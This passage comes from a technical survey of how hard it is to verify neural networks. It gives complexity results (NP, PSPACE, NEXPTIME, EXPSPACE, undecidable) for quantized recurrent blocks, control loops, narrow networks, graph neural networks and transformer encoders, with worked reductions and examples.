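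If the same network runs on 8-bit integers, it has only $2^{24}$ states, about 17 million, and a laptop can check them all. The counters cannot go above 127, so the network no longer simulates the machine. Noise can also limit the computational power of real-valued systems. Šíma's tutorial reports that recurrent networks with analog noise are at most as powerful as finite automata. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that reachability is PSPACE-complete for robust real-valued systems, which are roughly those where tiny disturbances do not change which states are reachable.

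The results for recurrent blocks also apply to a controller and plant model in a loop, provided that both use a fixed-point format whose bit-width is given in unary and the plant model runs in polynomial time. The problem is NP-complete when the horizon is given in unary. For a controller that acts ten times a second, the horizon is 100 steps for ten seconds and 36,000 for an hour. With no horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if the plant only copies the command.

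These bounds apply to a model of the plant in which the car moves in increments of 1/16 of a metre, whereas a real car moves continuously. To account for the difference, one can add a disturbance to the model at every time step, large enough to cover the rounding error. The algorithm then guesses the disturbance too, and the complexity classes stay the same. If this model is safe, so is the real system, but a violation in the model may be a false alarm.

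#### Properties that need an infinite path

Rounding can also break a controller that works in exact arithmetic. Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u and the controller computes u = −relu(x/4), which reduces a positive x by a quarter at each step. Starting from x = 1, exact arithmetic brings x below 0.25 after five steps. In a format with two binary places and halves rounded up, the values are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The next correction would be 0.0625, which rounds to zero, so x stays at 0.25 forever. The quantized loop therefore violates the property "eventually x < 0.25", which the exact loop satisfies, and the counterexample is an infinite path.

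Bollig's lecture notes give a typical requirement for such systems, which is that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, its value soon falls back below that threshold. LTL can express this if the atomic propositions are linear inequalities over the state. Cheng's algorithm decides whether a quantized loop meets the requirement in polynomial memory, so checking full LTL properties is no harder here than checking reachability.

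#### Verifying loops in practice

Current tools mostly assume real-valued states and a short horizon. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, presents a branch-and-bound verifier for neural controllers. The verifier takes a fixed number of time steps, a set of possible disturbances and a set of unsafe states for each step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, explains that established tools such as NNV and Verisig 2.0 cannot give guarantees that hold for unlimited time, because they enclose the reachable states in a slightly larger set at each step and these approximation errors compound. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) notes that performance gets worse quickly as the horizon grows.

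This limit has a different cause from PSPACE-hardness. A verifier that follows a quantized loop's arithmetic exactly makes no approximation errors, but the loop can still have exponentially long paths. The usual way to avoid both problems is to find an invariant, a set of states that contains every initial state and no bad state, and that the system can never leave. The set of even numbers was such an invariant for the counter that adds two.

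*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this idea to a neural controller for highway driving. A theorem prover first establishes that the car stays safe indefinitely as long as every command satisfies a condition, and it supplies an invariant that describes the states the car can reach. The next step is to show that the network's output meets the condition for every input within the invariant. This step concerns only a single run of the network, so it doesn't require reasoning about the loop.

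For a quantized network, that last step is ordinary certification and is in coNP. Finding the invariant is the hard part, and a short one may not exist. Suppose every safe quantized loop had an invariant with a polynomial-length description and a fast membership test. One could then decide safety by guessing the invariant and checking that no state in it leads outside, which has the "there exists, for all" form of Σ₂. Since safety is PSPACE-complete, all of PSPACE would lie in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and if they are right, some safe loops have no short invariant of this kind.

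## Networks with few neurons per layer

The hardness proofs at 3 bits all need wide layers. The 3SAT reduction uses one neuron per clause, and the recurrent block uses several for every bit of memory. If layer width and bit-width are both fixed, these constructions no longer fit, and verification takes polynomial time however deep the network is. Verification becomes hard again with longer numbers, because a single number can hold an assignment to a thousand variables or a computer's entire memory.

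### Following every value at once

Suppose each layer of a quantized network has w neurons with b bits per number. The values in a layer then form a vector of wb bits, so at most $2^{wb}$ different vectors are possible. An algorithm can keep a table with one bit for each of them:

1. Mark every input vector that the input condition allows.
2. For each marked vector, compute the next layer's values, with the format's own rounding and clipping, and mark the result in a new table.
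3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Report a violation if the last table has a marked vector that meets the output condition.

The running time is linear in the number of layers. With 4 neurons per layer and 4 bits, the table has 65,536 entries, and a 100-layer network takes at most 6.6 million layer evaluations. With 8 bits, the table has about 4.3 billion entries and takes up half a gigabyte, and a 100-layer network takes up to 430 billion evaluations, which is still feasible. With 8 neurons at 8 bits, there are as many vectors as the 64-bit counter has states. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time only if wb grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size.

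The last table contains exactly the reachable outputs, so the algorithm can also certify that a network is safe. If each entry holds a count instead of a bit, the algorithm counts the violating inputs exactly, which is #P-complete for wide networks.

A network with wide hidden layers can still be easy to check if it has few inputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have 50 neurons per hidden layer, far too many for the table, but only five inputs each. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, add a first layer that rounds the inputs to a grid, then verify the network by running it on every grid point, so the number of runs depends only on the grid.

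### Many inputs

An image classifier with narrow hidden layers may still have 784 inputs, too many to list every image in a table. But if the input condition gives each pixel its own range, the algorithm can read the pixels one at a time and store only the running sums of the first layer's neurons. For example, a neuron might compute 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, where each input is 0 or 1. The possible sums are 0 and 3 after the first input; 0, 2, 3 and 5 after the second; and every integer from −1 to 5 after the third. For n inputs, the number of different sums grows with the total size of the weights, while the number of input vectors grows as $2^n$.

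For w neurons, the algorithm keeps a vector of w running sums. If the network rounds only after adding everything up, there are at most about $(n\cdot 2^{2b})^w$ such vectors. This is polynomial in n for fixed w and b, but for 784 pixels, 4 neurons and 4 bits it is about 10²¹. In Alsmann and colleagues' definition of fixed-point arithmetic, every operation rounds and clips its result, which keeps each running sum to b bits. The table of possible vectors then has 65,536 entries, and reading all 784 pixels takes at most 822 million updates.

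In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) apply the running-sum idea to single neurons with 0/1 inputs and outputs. They turn each neuron into a decision diagram, a flow chart that reads the inputs in a fixed order. If the weights and threshold are integers, the diagram's size is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. This let them handle networks with hundreds of features, where an earlier method had managed only dozens. Combining the diagrams of many neurons can still be hard.

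Running sums also make it easier to solve the games in which two players take turns setting the inputs, which are PSPACE-complete for wide networks. Working backwards from the last input, the algorithm marks the running sums from which a given player can force a win. For fixed w and b, this takes polynomial time regardless of the number of rounds.

The method fails if the weights have many bits, because a single neuron can then encode subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given target. The integers are the weights, each input is 0 or 1, and the forbidden output is the target. Quantization makes this problem hard. In exact arithmetic, where the inputs can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, it is trivial.

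It also fails if skip connections feed the inputs to later layers. Two neurons per layer are then enough for NP-hardness at 3 bits. One is a clause neuron from the 3SAT reduction, whose output h is 1 if the input violates the clause. The other computes v′ = relu(v − h), starting from v = 1, so at the end v is 1 exactly when the input satisfies every clause. An algorithm that keeps only v and h from layer to layer loses the variables' values, which later clauses may need.

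### Exact arithmetic at layer width 4

In exact arithmetic, a fixed layer width does not limit the number of possible vectors, because a real number can have any number of digits. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verifying a feed-forward ReLU network of layer width 4 is NP-complete, even if the network has a single input between 0 and 1. Their reduction from 3SAT encodes an assignment as one number in base 4, using the digit 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". The network extracts the digits one at a time and evaluates the clauses. A formula with 1,000 variables needs 1,000 base-4 digits, or 2,000 bits, whereas an 8-bit number can encode only four variables.

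At layer width 1, verification takes polynomial time. Each layer can only stretch or flip the function and cut off its values on one side, so the graph of the whole network has at most three pieces: flat, sloped and flat again. Two neurons can compute the tent function 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it k times gives a zigzag with $2^k$ pieces. Whether verification is hard at widths 2 and 3 remains open. If the input must be a valid encoding of an assignment, the problem is NP-complete at width 3, and only width 2 is open.

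The network needs the extra neuron because its input can be any number between 0 and 1, and hardly any of these encode an assignment. *Fractal Gadgets* therefore adds a test for valid encodings, built from a piecewise linear function that two neurons per layer can compute. After n applications, this function is zero only for inputs very close to one of the $2^n$ valid encodings. The test must be extremely precise because evaluating m clauses can magnify an error by a factor on the order of $4^{mn}$ or more.

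### A Turing machine in four numbers

*Iterated Narrow Networks*, by Bournez and colleagues, shows that verifying recurrent ReLU blocks ranges from NP-complete to undecidable, depending on the step limit, even at layer width 4. Unrolling such a block for a polynomial number of steps gives a second proof that verifying width-4 feed-forward networks is NP-complete.

The block simulates a Turing machine, a device with finitely many internal states whose head moves along a tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. It keeps four numbers:

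- x₁ holds the tape to the left of the head, nearest cell first.
- x₂ holds the machine's internal state in its first few digits, followed by the tape from the head onwards.
- x₃ is scratch space.
- x₄ is a flag for invalid inputs.

As in the stacks for state space models, the tape is a base-4 fraction that uses only the digits 1 and 3, here for the bits 0 and 1. In ordinary binary, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would have the same encoding. Reading the first bit would also require a function that jumps at ½, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. With the digits 1 and 3, a number that starts with 1 lies between ¼ and ½, and one that starts with 3 lies between ¾ and 1. The gap leaves room for a continuous function that reads the first digit:

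$$\mathrm{lead}(x)=1+8\,\mathrm{relu}\bigl(x-\tfrac12\bigr)-8\,\mathrm{relu}\bigl(x-\tfrac34\bigr).$$

As with the stacks, the block deletes the first digit by computing 4x − lead(x) and adds a digit d by computing (x + d)/4. Suppose the machine reads a 1, writes a 0 and moves one cell to the right. Leaving out the digits for the internal state, the two tape numbers change as follows:

| | Left of the head | From the head onwards |
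|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 1 → 0.13 in base 4 = 0.4375 | 1, 0, 1 → 0.313 in base 4 = 0.859375 |
| After | 0, 0, 1 → 0.113 in base 4 = 0.359375 | 0, 1 → 0.13 in base 4 = 0.4375 |

Every deletion multiplies the number and any error in it by 4. Twenty deletions turn an error of one part in a trillion into an error of about 1, so a simulation of unlimited length has to be exact.

#### The flag

The initial states in a verification problem usually form a box, and almost no point in a box encodes a tape. Without a safeguard, the block might take a meaningless starting point to an accepting state for reasons that have nothing to do with the machine. The block cannot first move each point to a valid encoding, because every continuous function from a box to the set of valid encodings is constant. Instead, it checks each digit when that digit reaches the front, using the function

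$$\mathrm{err}(y)=\mathrm{relu}(1-y)+\mathrm{relu}\bigl(\tfrac12-|y-\tfrac52|\bigr),\qquad y=4x.$$

For y between 0 and 4, this error is zero exactly when the first digit of x can be 1 or 3. At every step, x₄ becomes the larger of its old value and the new error, so it never decreases. For example, if x₁ = ⅛, the first digit is 0 and the error is ½. From then on, x₄ is at least ½, so the state can't enter the bad set, which contains only states with x₄ = 0.

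A binary step limit leads to NEXPTIME because the starting point can be chosen from the box, and its numbers can hold an exponentially long guess that the machine then checks. For a fixed starting input, the corresponding Turing-machine problem is only EXPTIME-complete.

### The same machine with b bits

A b-bit number holds about b/2 base-4 digits, so a quantized version of the block simulates a machine with about b/2 tape cells, or roughly 30 cells for 64-bit numbers. The block has at most $2^{4b}$ states, so reachability is decidable even without a step limit. If b is given in unary, the problem is in PSPACE, because the guessing algorithm for recurrent networks needs about 8b bits for the state and the step count, or one kilobyte for 1,000-bit numbers.

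Bournez and colleagues prove their lower bounds for exact arithmetic. The matching PSPACE lower bound for quantized blocks is a derivation from their construction:

1. Choose one Turing machine that solves a PSPACE-complete problem, and let s be the number of tape cells it needs for inputs of length n. This number is polynomial in n.
2. Build the block for this machine, with weights that are all binary fractions, such as 8 or ¼. Unwritten tape is the number 0, which a gap separates from every number that starts with 1 or 3.
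3. Choose a format with 2s bits after the point and a fixed number of spare bits for intermediate results. Every value then fits exactly, so rounding and clipping never change anything.
4. Start from the encoding of the machine's input, and define a state as bad if the first digits of x₂ encode the accepting state.

The block reaches a bad state exactly when the machine accepts. Since the starting point is a valid encoding, the flag is unnecessary, and three neurons per layer are enough. The weights are the same for every instance, and only the starting point and the bit-width change. If the bit-width is written in binary, the tape can be exponentially long, and the same argument gives EXPSPACE-completeness, as for state space models.

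In *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016), Bazille, Bournez and colleagues proved a closely related theorem about continuous piecewise linear functions on the unit square, with both coordinates rounded down to a multiple of $2^{-n}$ after every step. Reachability is PSPACE-complete if $n$ is given in unary, and their proof also chooses the precision so that rounding never alters the simulated tape. A quantized network rounds after every layer, which is why the derivation above needs spare bits. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) shows more generally that reachability is PSPACE-complete for suitable systems whose answers do not change when the precision is limited to polynomially many bits. In this result, precision corresponds to memory.

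The quantized block is also easier to verify than the exact one when the step limit is written in binary, because the problem is PSPACE-complete instead of NEXPTIME-complete. With a unary limit, both problems are NP-complete. If the bit-width is fixed, the quantized block has a constant number of states, so searching all of them takes polynomial time for any step limit.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, use a small number of discrete states to check a real control loop. They round the inputs to the ACAS Xu networks (the relative position of the two aircraft, the heading and both speeds) but keep the aircraft's motion continuous. Their algorithm works backwards from collisions, one second at a time, and runs the networks on each rounded state that could have come before. When it failed to prove the rounded system safe, they rounded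 more finely until they found collisions in the original system too, even under favourable assumptions such as perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. Under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed, the method proved the rounded system safe.

### Which sizes matter

If the number of inputs and neurons is fixed and the specifications are linear, verification takes polynomial time even when the numbers are many bits long. Rounding, clipping and ReLU then leave a fixed number of cases to check, and each case is an integer program with a fixed number of variables. Hendrik Lenstra showed in 1983 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time.

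Width makes verification hard, even with only the single layer of clause neurons from the 3SAT reduction. For exact arithmetic, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and one output to any full-dimensional region of allowed inputs.

In the table below, specifications are linear, the bit-width is given in unary, and the inputs count as a layer. "Steps" is the number of times the network runs on its own output.

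| Layer width | Depth | Bit-width | Steps | Finding a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | grows | fixed | one | polynomial time |
| fixed | grows | fixed | no limit | polynomial time |
| fixed | fixed | grows | one | polynomial time |
| grows | fixed | fixed | one | NP-complete |
| fixed, at least 4 | grows | grows | one | NP-complete |
| grows | fixed | fixed | no limit | PSPACE-complete |
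| fixed, at least 4 | fixed | grows | no limit | PSPACE-complete |
| fixed, at least 4 | grows | exact arithmetic | one | NP-complete |
| fixed, at least 4 | fixed | exact arithmetic | no limit | undecidable |

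## Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as its input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes or a social network with accounts as nodes. Each node v starts with a short list of numbers, its features. In every layer, each node adds up its neighbours' numbers and feeds the sums, together with its own numbers, into a small feed-forward network that computes its new numbers:

$$x_v^{(i)}=N_i\Bigl(x_v^{(i-1)},\ \textstyle\sum_{w}x_w^{(i-1)}\Bigr),$$

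where w runs over the neighbours of v. All nodes share the same $N_i$, so one network works on graphs of any size. After the last layer, an output network turns the numbers of one chosen node into a score for that node. The edges have a direction, and a node's neighbours are the nodes its arrows point to.

Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, study guarantees for quantized networks of this kind. Given a graph network, a linear condition on a node's input features and a linear condition on the network's output for that node, the problem is to decide whether, in every graph, every node that meets the input condition also meets the output condition. In their example, a bot detector has to flag every account that sends 100 or more messages a minute. The input condition is x ≥ 100, where x is the number of messages a minute,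 and the output condition is y ≥ 0.6, where y is the score and 0.6 is the threshold for reporting a bot.

For a detector that computes y = relu(x/125), the guarantee holds because 100 messages already give a score of 0.8, but it would fail with a threshold of 0.9. This detector is easy to check because its score doesn't depend on any other account. In general, certification is PSPACE-complete, even with 3-bit numbers.

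### Why a fixed bit-width does not lead to NP

With a fixed number format, verifying a feed-forward network is in NP because a violating input is short. A graph network's description fixes how many numbers each node has, but not how many nodes there are. Information travels one edge per layer, so with $L$ layers a node's score can depend on everything within $L$ edges of it. If each node can have $d$ neighbours, there may be on the order of $d^L$ nodes within that distance, or about $10^{14}$ for 20 layers and 5 neighbours. Guessing such a graph and running the network on it takes exponential time, which only puts verification in NEXPTIME.

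If the number of layers is fixed and the limit on neighbours is written in unary, the relevant part of the graph has polynomial size, so verification is in NP. With 3 layers and 5 neighbours, for example, this part has at most 156 nodes. PSPACE-hardness therefore requires networks whose depth grows.

### Searching one branch at a time

Sälzer and colleagues first translate the network into a logic. Its expressions combine features and constants using addition, multiplication by a constant, the activation function and an operator agg, where agg(e) is the sum of e over a node's neighbours. A formula compares expressions with constants. The logic resembles a temporal logic in that agg, like the "next" operator, moves the evaluation one edge along.

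Consider a small detector with two layers and 8-bit integers. Its score is the number of messages an account sends, minus the number sent by the accounts that its neighbours follow:

$$s=\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{agg}(x)),\qquad y=\mathrm{relu}(x-\mathrm{agg}(s)).$$

If the detector flags accounts with y ≥ 60, a counterexample to the guarantee is a node with x ≥ 100 and y < 60. The translation stores each repeated expression once. Otherwise the formula could double in length with every layer, because each layer uses the previous layer's values at both the node and its neighbours.

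The search can assume that the counterexample is a tree. If two neighbours of a node share a neighbour, we can give each of them its own copy without changing any sum. The search guesses values at the top of the tree and then looks for neighbours that produce them. Call the top account R and the two accounts it follows A and B:

| Account visited | Required value | Guess | Running total for agg(s) at R |
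|---|---|---|---|
| R | x ≥ 100 and y < 60 | x = 100 and agg(s) = 50, with s = 30 at A and s = 20 at B | 0 |
| A | s = 30 | A follows two accounts, with x = 10 and x = 20 | 30 |
| B | s = 20 | B follows one account, with x = 20 | 50 |

After the step for A, the search deletes A and everything below it and keeps only the total of 30. After the step for B, the total matches the guess of 50. R's score is 100 − 50 = 50, so an account that sends 100 messages a minute escapes detection. The input condition applies only to R, so the search can choose any features for the other accounts.

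At any time, the search stores one branch of the tree and the running totals along it. For the network with 20 layers, a branch has 21 nodes. If each node has 1,000 intermediate values of 8 bits, the branch takes 21 kilobytes, even though the whole tree may have $10^{14}$ nodes. By Savitch's theorem, the problem is therefore in PSPACE.

#### Conditions for the upper bound

The bit-width must be given in unary so that a single value fits in polynomial memory. The activation function can be any function that can be evaluated in polynomial memory in the given format, including ReLU and truncated ReLU, min(1, relu(z)). The method also works with a maximum, a mean or a weighted sum instead of the plain sum over neighbours.

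The limit on the number of neighbours may be written in unary or binary, or there may be no limit. If a node can have exponentially many neighbours, the search visits them one at a time and counts them. The m running sums, of b bits each, can take at most $2^{mb}$ combinations of values. When a combination recurs, we can remove the neighbours visited in between, as with a repeated state on a path, so $2^{mb}$ neighbours are always enough and the count fits in about mb bits.

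The input condition can also refer to other nodes. For example, another of Sälzer and colleagues' guarantees requires the detector to flag every account whose friends together send more than 1,000 messages a minute. The logic expresses this condition as agg(x) > 1000, and the complexity stays the same.

### Quantifiers as levels of a tree

The lower bound comes from TQBF by way of modal logic, which has operators for "some neighbour satisfies p" and "every neighbour satisfies p". If p is 0 or 1 at each node and t stands for truncated ReLU, a graph network can compute these operators as

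$$t\bigl(\mathrm{agg}(p)\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-t\bigl(\mathrm{agg}(1-p)\bigr).$$

The tree for the formula ∀a ∃b (a ≠ b) has a root, two nodes below it for a = 0 and a = 1, and two nodes below each of those for b = 0 and b = 1. The four bottom nodes compute whether a and b differ, which gives 0, 1, 1, 0. Each middle node applies the first operator and gets 1, since one of its neighbours has a 1. The root applies the second operator and also gets 1, so the formula is true. For ∃a ∀b (a ≠ b), the middle nodes use the second operator instead, and both they and the root get 0.

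Since the input can be any graph, the network must also check that the graph contains the full tree. At each level, a node must have one neighbour where the next variable is 0 and one where it is 1, and all its neighbours must keep the values of the earlier variables. (The published formula for keeping a value is p ↔ □p, where □p means "every neighbour satisfies p". When p is false, this guarantees only that at least one neighbour also has p false, so the proof needs separate implications for true and false values.) With n variables, the bottom level has $2^n$ nodes with different labels. Every graph that passes the check therefore has at least $2^n$ nodes, so some unsafe networks have no small counterexample.

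If each node has at most two neighbours, no sum exceeds 2, so three bits are enough. If the number of neighbours is unlimited, Sälzer and colleagues require a format that clips. In a 3-bit format that wraps around, eight neighbours with p = 1 would add up to 0, and the network would give the same result as if none of them satisfied p.

### Depth in place of time

Schwarzentruber (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* that a graph whose features are all 0 or 1 is a Kripke structure. The nodes are the states, the features are the atomic propositions and the edges are the transitions. Running a graph neural network on a given graph takes only polynomial time and corresponds to model checking, since it evaluates a formula in a known structure. Verifying the network corresponds to satisfiability, since it means searching for a structure. For LTL, model checking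 and satisfiability are both PSPACE-complete, but for graph neural networks only verification is.

Verification is thus in the same complexity class as model checking succinct systems, with depth in a tree of neighbours replacing time. A path in a succinct system can have exponentially many steps, but no branch of the tree is longer than the number of layers, so the tree's exponential size comes from branching. The search therefore most closely resembles the recursive evaluation of TQBF.

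### Adding a sum over all nodes

To decide whether a molecule is toxic, a graph neural network has to combine information from all the atoms. It can do this with a global readout, a sum over every node in the graph, which may be available at each layer alongside the sum over neighbours. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) proved that with readout, finding a counterexample is NEXPTIME-complete and certification is coNEXPTIME-complete. Adding readout takes the problem out of PSPACE, unless PSPACE equals NEXPTIME.

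The branch-by-branch search no longer works because every node contributes to the global sum at every layer. The nodes at the bottom of the tree now need neighbours of their own, and so do those neighbours. The branches are also no longer independent, because a global sum can require that exactly one node has a certain label, which forces two branches to meet at the same node.

The lower bound follows from a reduction from the NEXPTIME-complete problem of filling a grid of $2^n$ by $2^n$ cells with matching tiles. Each cell is represented by a node that stores its tile, row and column. Edges lead to the neighboring cells to the east and north through intermediate nodes that mark the direction. The global sum limits the number of cells to $4^n$, so each position has exactly one node. Going east and then north therefore leads to the same node as going north and then east.

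Counting the cells takes numbers of at least 2n bits, so this proof does not apply to a fixed format. But as far as anyone knows, a fixed format does not bring the problem back into PSPACE, because with clipping a readout can express "every node in the graph satisfies p", and satisfiability for basic modal logic with this operator is already EXPTIME-complete.

For the upper bound, Chernobrovkin and colleagues sort nodes into types. A type specifies the value of every expression in the formula, so m expressions with b-bit values give at most $2^{mb}$ types. All nodes of one type can have the same neighbours, so it is enough to guess which types occur, how often, and what neighbours each type has. This description is at most exponentially long.

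The proof assumes that sums clip and that the network adds values in a fixed order, sorted by size. The order matters because clipping can change the result. With 8-bit integers, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, because the first sum clips to 127, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. Chernobrovkin and colleagues acknowledge that real implementations may not follow the assumed order.

They also consider counterexamples with at most N nodes, with N written in unary. The whole graph is then a short witness, and deciding whether such a counterexample exists is NP-complete, with or without readout. Their prototype translates a trained network into C code and passes it to a bounded model checker. Its running time rose dramatically when the graph grew from one node to two, so the lower complexity did not make the problem easy in practice.

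### Unlimited precision

Exact arithmetic makes some of these problems much harder. The table compares the quantized results with those in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024), where the initial features come from a finite set but the weights and intermediate values are exact:

| Arithmetic | Sum over neighbours | With global readout |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized, bit-width in unary | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
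| Exact, truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | undecidable on undirected graphs |
| Exact, ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete; undecidable on undirected graphs | undecidable |

With truncated ReLU and no readout, exact arithmetic does not increase the complexity of verification as long as the features come from a finite set. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) shows that when the features can be arbitrary fractions, finding a counterexample is NEXPTIME-hard, even if no node has more than three neighbours. The idea for the proof came from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

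The proof lays out Savitch's midpoint recursion as a graph. Each node stores the first and last memory contents of a stretch of a computation. Its two children do the same for the first and second halves of that stretch, and the network checks that the first half ends with the memory contents that start the second. Each leaf covers a single step. A tree with $n$ levels below the root covers $2^n$ steps, and a fraction with enough digits can hold an exponentially long tape.

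If a quantized network's bit-width is written in unary, a number can encode only a tape of polynomial length. The same tree then describes a computation that uses polynomial memory, which matches the PSPACE bound. If the bit-width is written in binary, a number can again encode an exponentially long tape, so Sälzer's construction should make verification NEXPTIME-hard for quantized networks too, even with linear specifications.

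## Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, reads a sequence of symbols and computes a vector of numbers for each position. Its attention layers let each position draw on the vectors of other positions at any distance. A transformer's memory grows with its input, unlike the fixed-size hidden state in which a recurrent network stores what it has read. When input length is unlimited, this growth can put verification outside PSPACE, even if the bit-width does not depend on input length.

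### Attention

The network first turns each symbol into a vector and adds a position encoding, which depends on where the symbol stands. In each layer, position i then compares itself with every position j. With $x_i$ for the vector at position i,

$$s_{ij}=\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle,\qquad x_i'=N\Bigl(x_i,\ \textstyle\sum_j\alpha_{ij}Vx_j\Bigr).$$

Q, K and V are matrices, N is a small feed-forward network, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant position j is to position i. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from the scores and sum to 1. The usual rule, softmax, makes them proportional to $e^{s_{ij}}$, so scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Theorists often study hard attention instead, which gives all the weight to the positions with the highest score. A layer can have several attention heads, each with its own matrices.

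Every position in an encoder can attend to the whole input, whereas a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, uses a mask to stop each position from attending to later ones.

### Does the encoder accept any word?

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study satisfiability for encoders, the same problem as for state space models: does a given encoder output 1 at the last position of at least one word? They obtain these results:

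| Arithmetic | Word length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, or precision that grows with the logarithm of the word length | unlimited | undecidable |
| Any | limit in unary | NP-complete |
| Any | limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width, periodic position encoding | unlimited | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width, arbitrary position encoding | unlimited | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

The undecidability and completeness results apply to an expressive class of encoders, which use hard attention and a position encoding that contains both the position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. When the word length is limited, the word itself is again the witness, and it may be exponentially long if the limit is written in binary.

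"Fixed-width" means that the bit-width does not depend on the length of the word, but it can differ between encoders. The size of an encoder includes its bit-width and the period of its position encoding, both in unary.

#### Periodic position encodings

A position encoding with period 100 gives positions 1, 101 and 201 the same code. For transformer encoders with periodic position encodings, Sälzer and colleagues show that any very long accepted word can be shortened by cutting out a stretch without changing any of the attention results. The shortest accepted word is therefore at most exponentially long, and an algorithm can guess it and run the encoder on it in exponential time.

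This NEXPTIME bound is loose if the network's sums do not depend on the order of addition. Without a mask, two positions with the same symbol and the same code have the same vector in every layer. The output then depends only on the last position's symbol and code and on how often each combination of symbol and code occurs. With 50 symbols and a period of 100, a list of 5,000 counts is enough to run the encoder on a word of any length. Each count has polynomially many bits, so the list is a short witness and the problem is in NP. The problem is also NP-hard, because a word can list the true variables of a 3SAT formula, one head per variable can test whether that variable occurs, and the ReLU gates from the feed-forward reduction can evaluate the clauses.

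An arbitrary encoding can give each of exponentially many positions its own code, which the NEXPTIME-hardness proof relies on. The list of counts is then exponentially long, but it still gives a NEXPTIME upper bound if the encoding depends only on the position as represented in the number format. In that case, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

### Checking a tiling by attention

The hardness proofs, like the one for graph networks with readout, use tiling problems, in which a grid must be filled with tiles whose touching edges match. If each row represents the contents of a computer's memory one step after the row before it, suitable tiles can enforce the computer's rules, so that a complete tiling records a computation.

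Sälzer and colleagues use a triangular grid with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, and the input word lists the tiles row by row. If r is the number of rows above the tile at position i, the tile below it is at position i + r + 1. For example, the fourth tile lies below the second. Two layers compute r from the position encoding. An attention head then gives each position j the score −|i + r + 1 − j|, which is highest at the tile below, and a feed-forward network checks whether the two tiles match.

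No number in this calculation grows faster than a polynomial in the length of the word, so logarithmic precision is enough for the undecidability proof. For a fixed-width encoder, the instance also specifies the height of the triangle. With up to a million kinds of tile and a triangle of a million rows, the word has about 500 billion tiles and the proof needs 121 bits per number. The encoder must also reject longer words, which it does by checking for the position just past the end of the triangle. The number format must clip values that overflow so that this position's code doesn't repeat.

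#### Addresses inside the word

A transformer does not need position encodings if its input word contains its own addresses. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, use a grid with $2^N$ columns and any number of rows. The word encodes each cell as an N-bit column number, a tile and a marker. Their transformers use masks and unique hard attention, which selects a single position with the highest score. In this construction, attention breaks ties by selecting the most recent position.

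Let N = 2, and suppose the network has reached column 10 of the second row. It has to find the cell in the same column of the first row, so it scores each earlier cell by the number of bits in its column number that match:

| Earlier cell | Matching bits |
|---|---|
| Row 1, column 00 | 1 |
| Row 1, column 01 | 0 |
| Row 1, column 10 | 2 |
| Row 1, column 11 | 1 |
| Row 2, column 00 | 1 |
| Row 2, column 01 | 0 |

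Attention selects column 10 of row 1, and the network compares the edges of the two tiles. Column 10 of row 3 has two perfect matches, and the tie-breaking rule selects the one in row 2.

Another attention operation reads the previous cell to check that the column number has gone up by one and that the tiles match horizontally. At the last position, attention searches for cells where a check failed, and the network accepts only if there are none.

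For N = 30, each row has about a billion cells, but the network handles only 30-bit addresses, and 6-bit integers are enough for the scores. A machine that reads the word once and cannot look back must store the entire previous row, about a billion tiles, to check the next one. The algorithm for state space models does not carry over to transformers because it keeps only the current hidden state, while later checks may depend on any cell of the previous row.

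### The same languages with shorter descriptions

Each row can hold the memory of a computer with $2^N$ cells, so satisfiability is EXPSPACE-hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that satisfiability and equivalence (whether two transformers accept the same words) are both EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with masks and unique hard attention. The upper bound allows arbitrary rational weights, and the lower bound holds even for integers whose bit-width does not grow with the word's length. Since PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, neither problem is in PSPACE.

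This seems at first to conflict with a known link between transformers and temporal logic. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, cite a proof by Yang, Chiang and Angluin that transformers with masked unique hard attention recognize exactly the languages that LTL can define, and LTL satisfiability is only PSPACE-complete.

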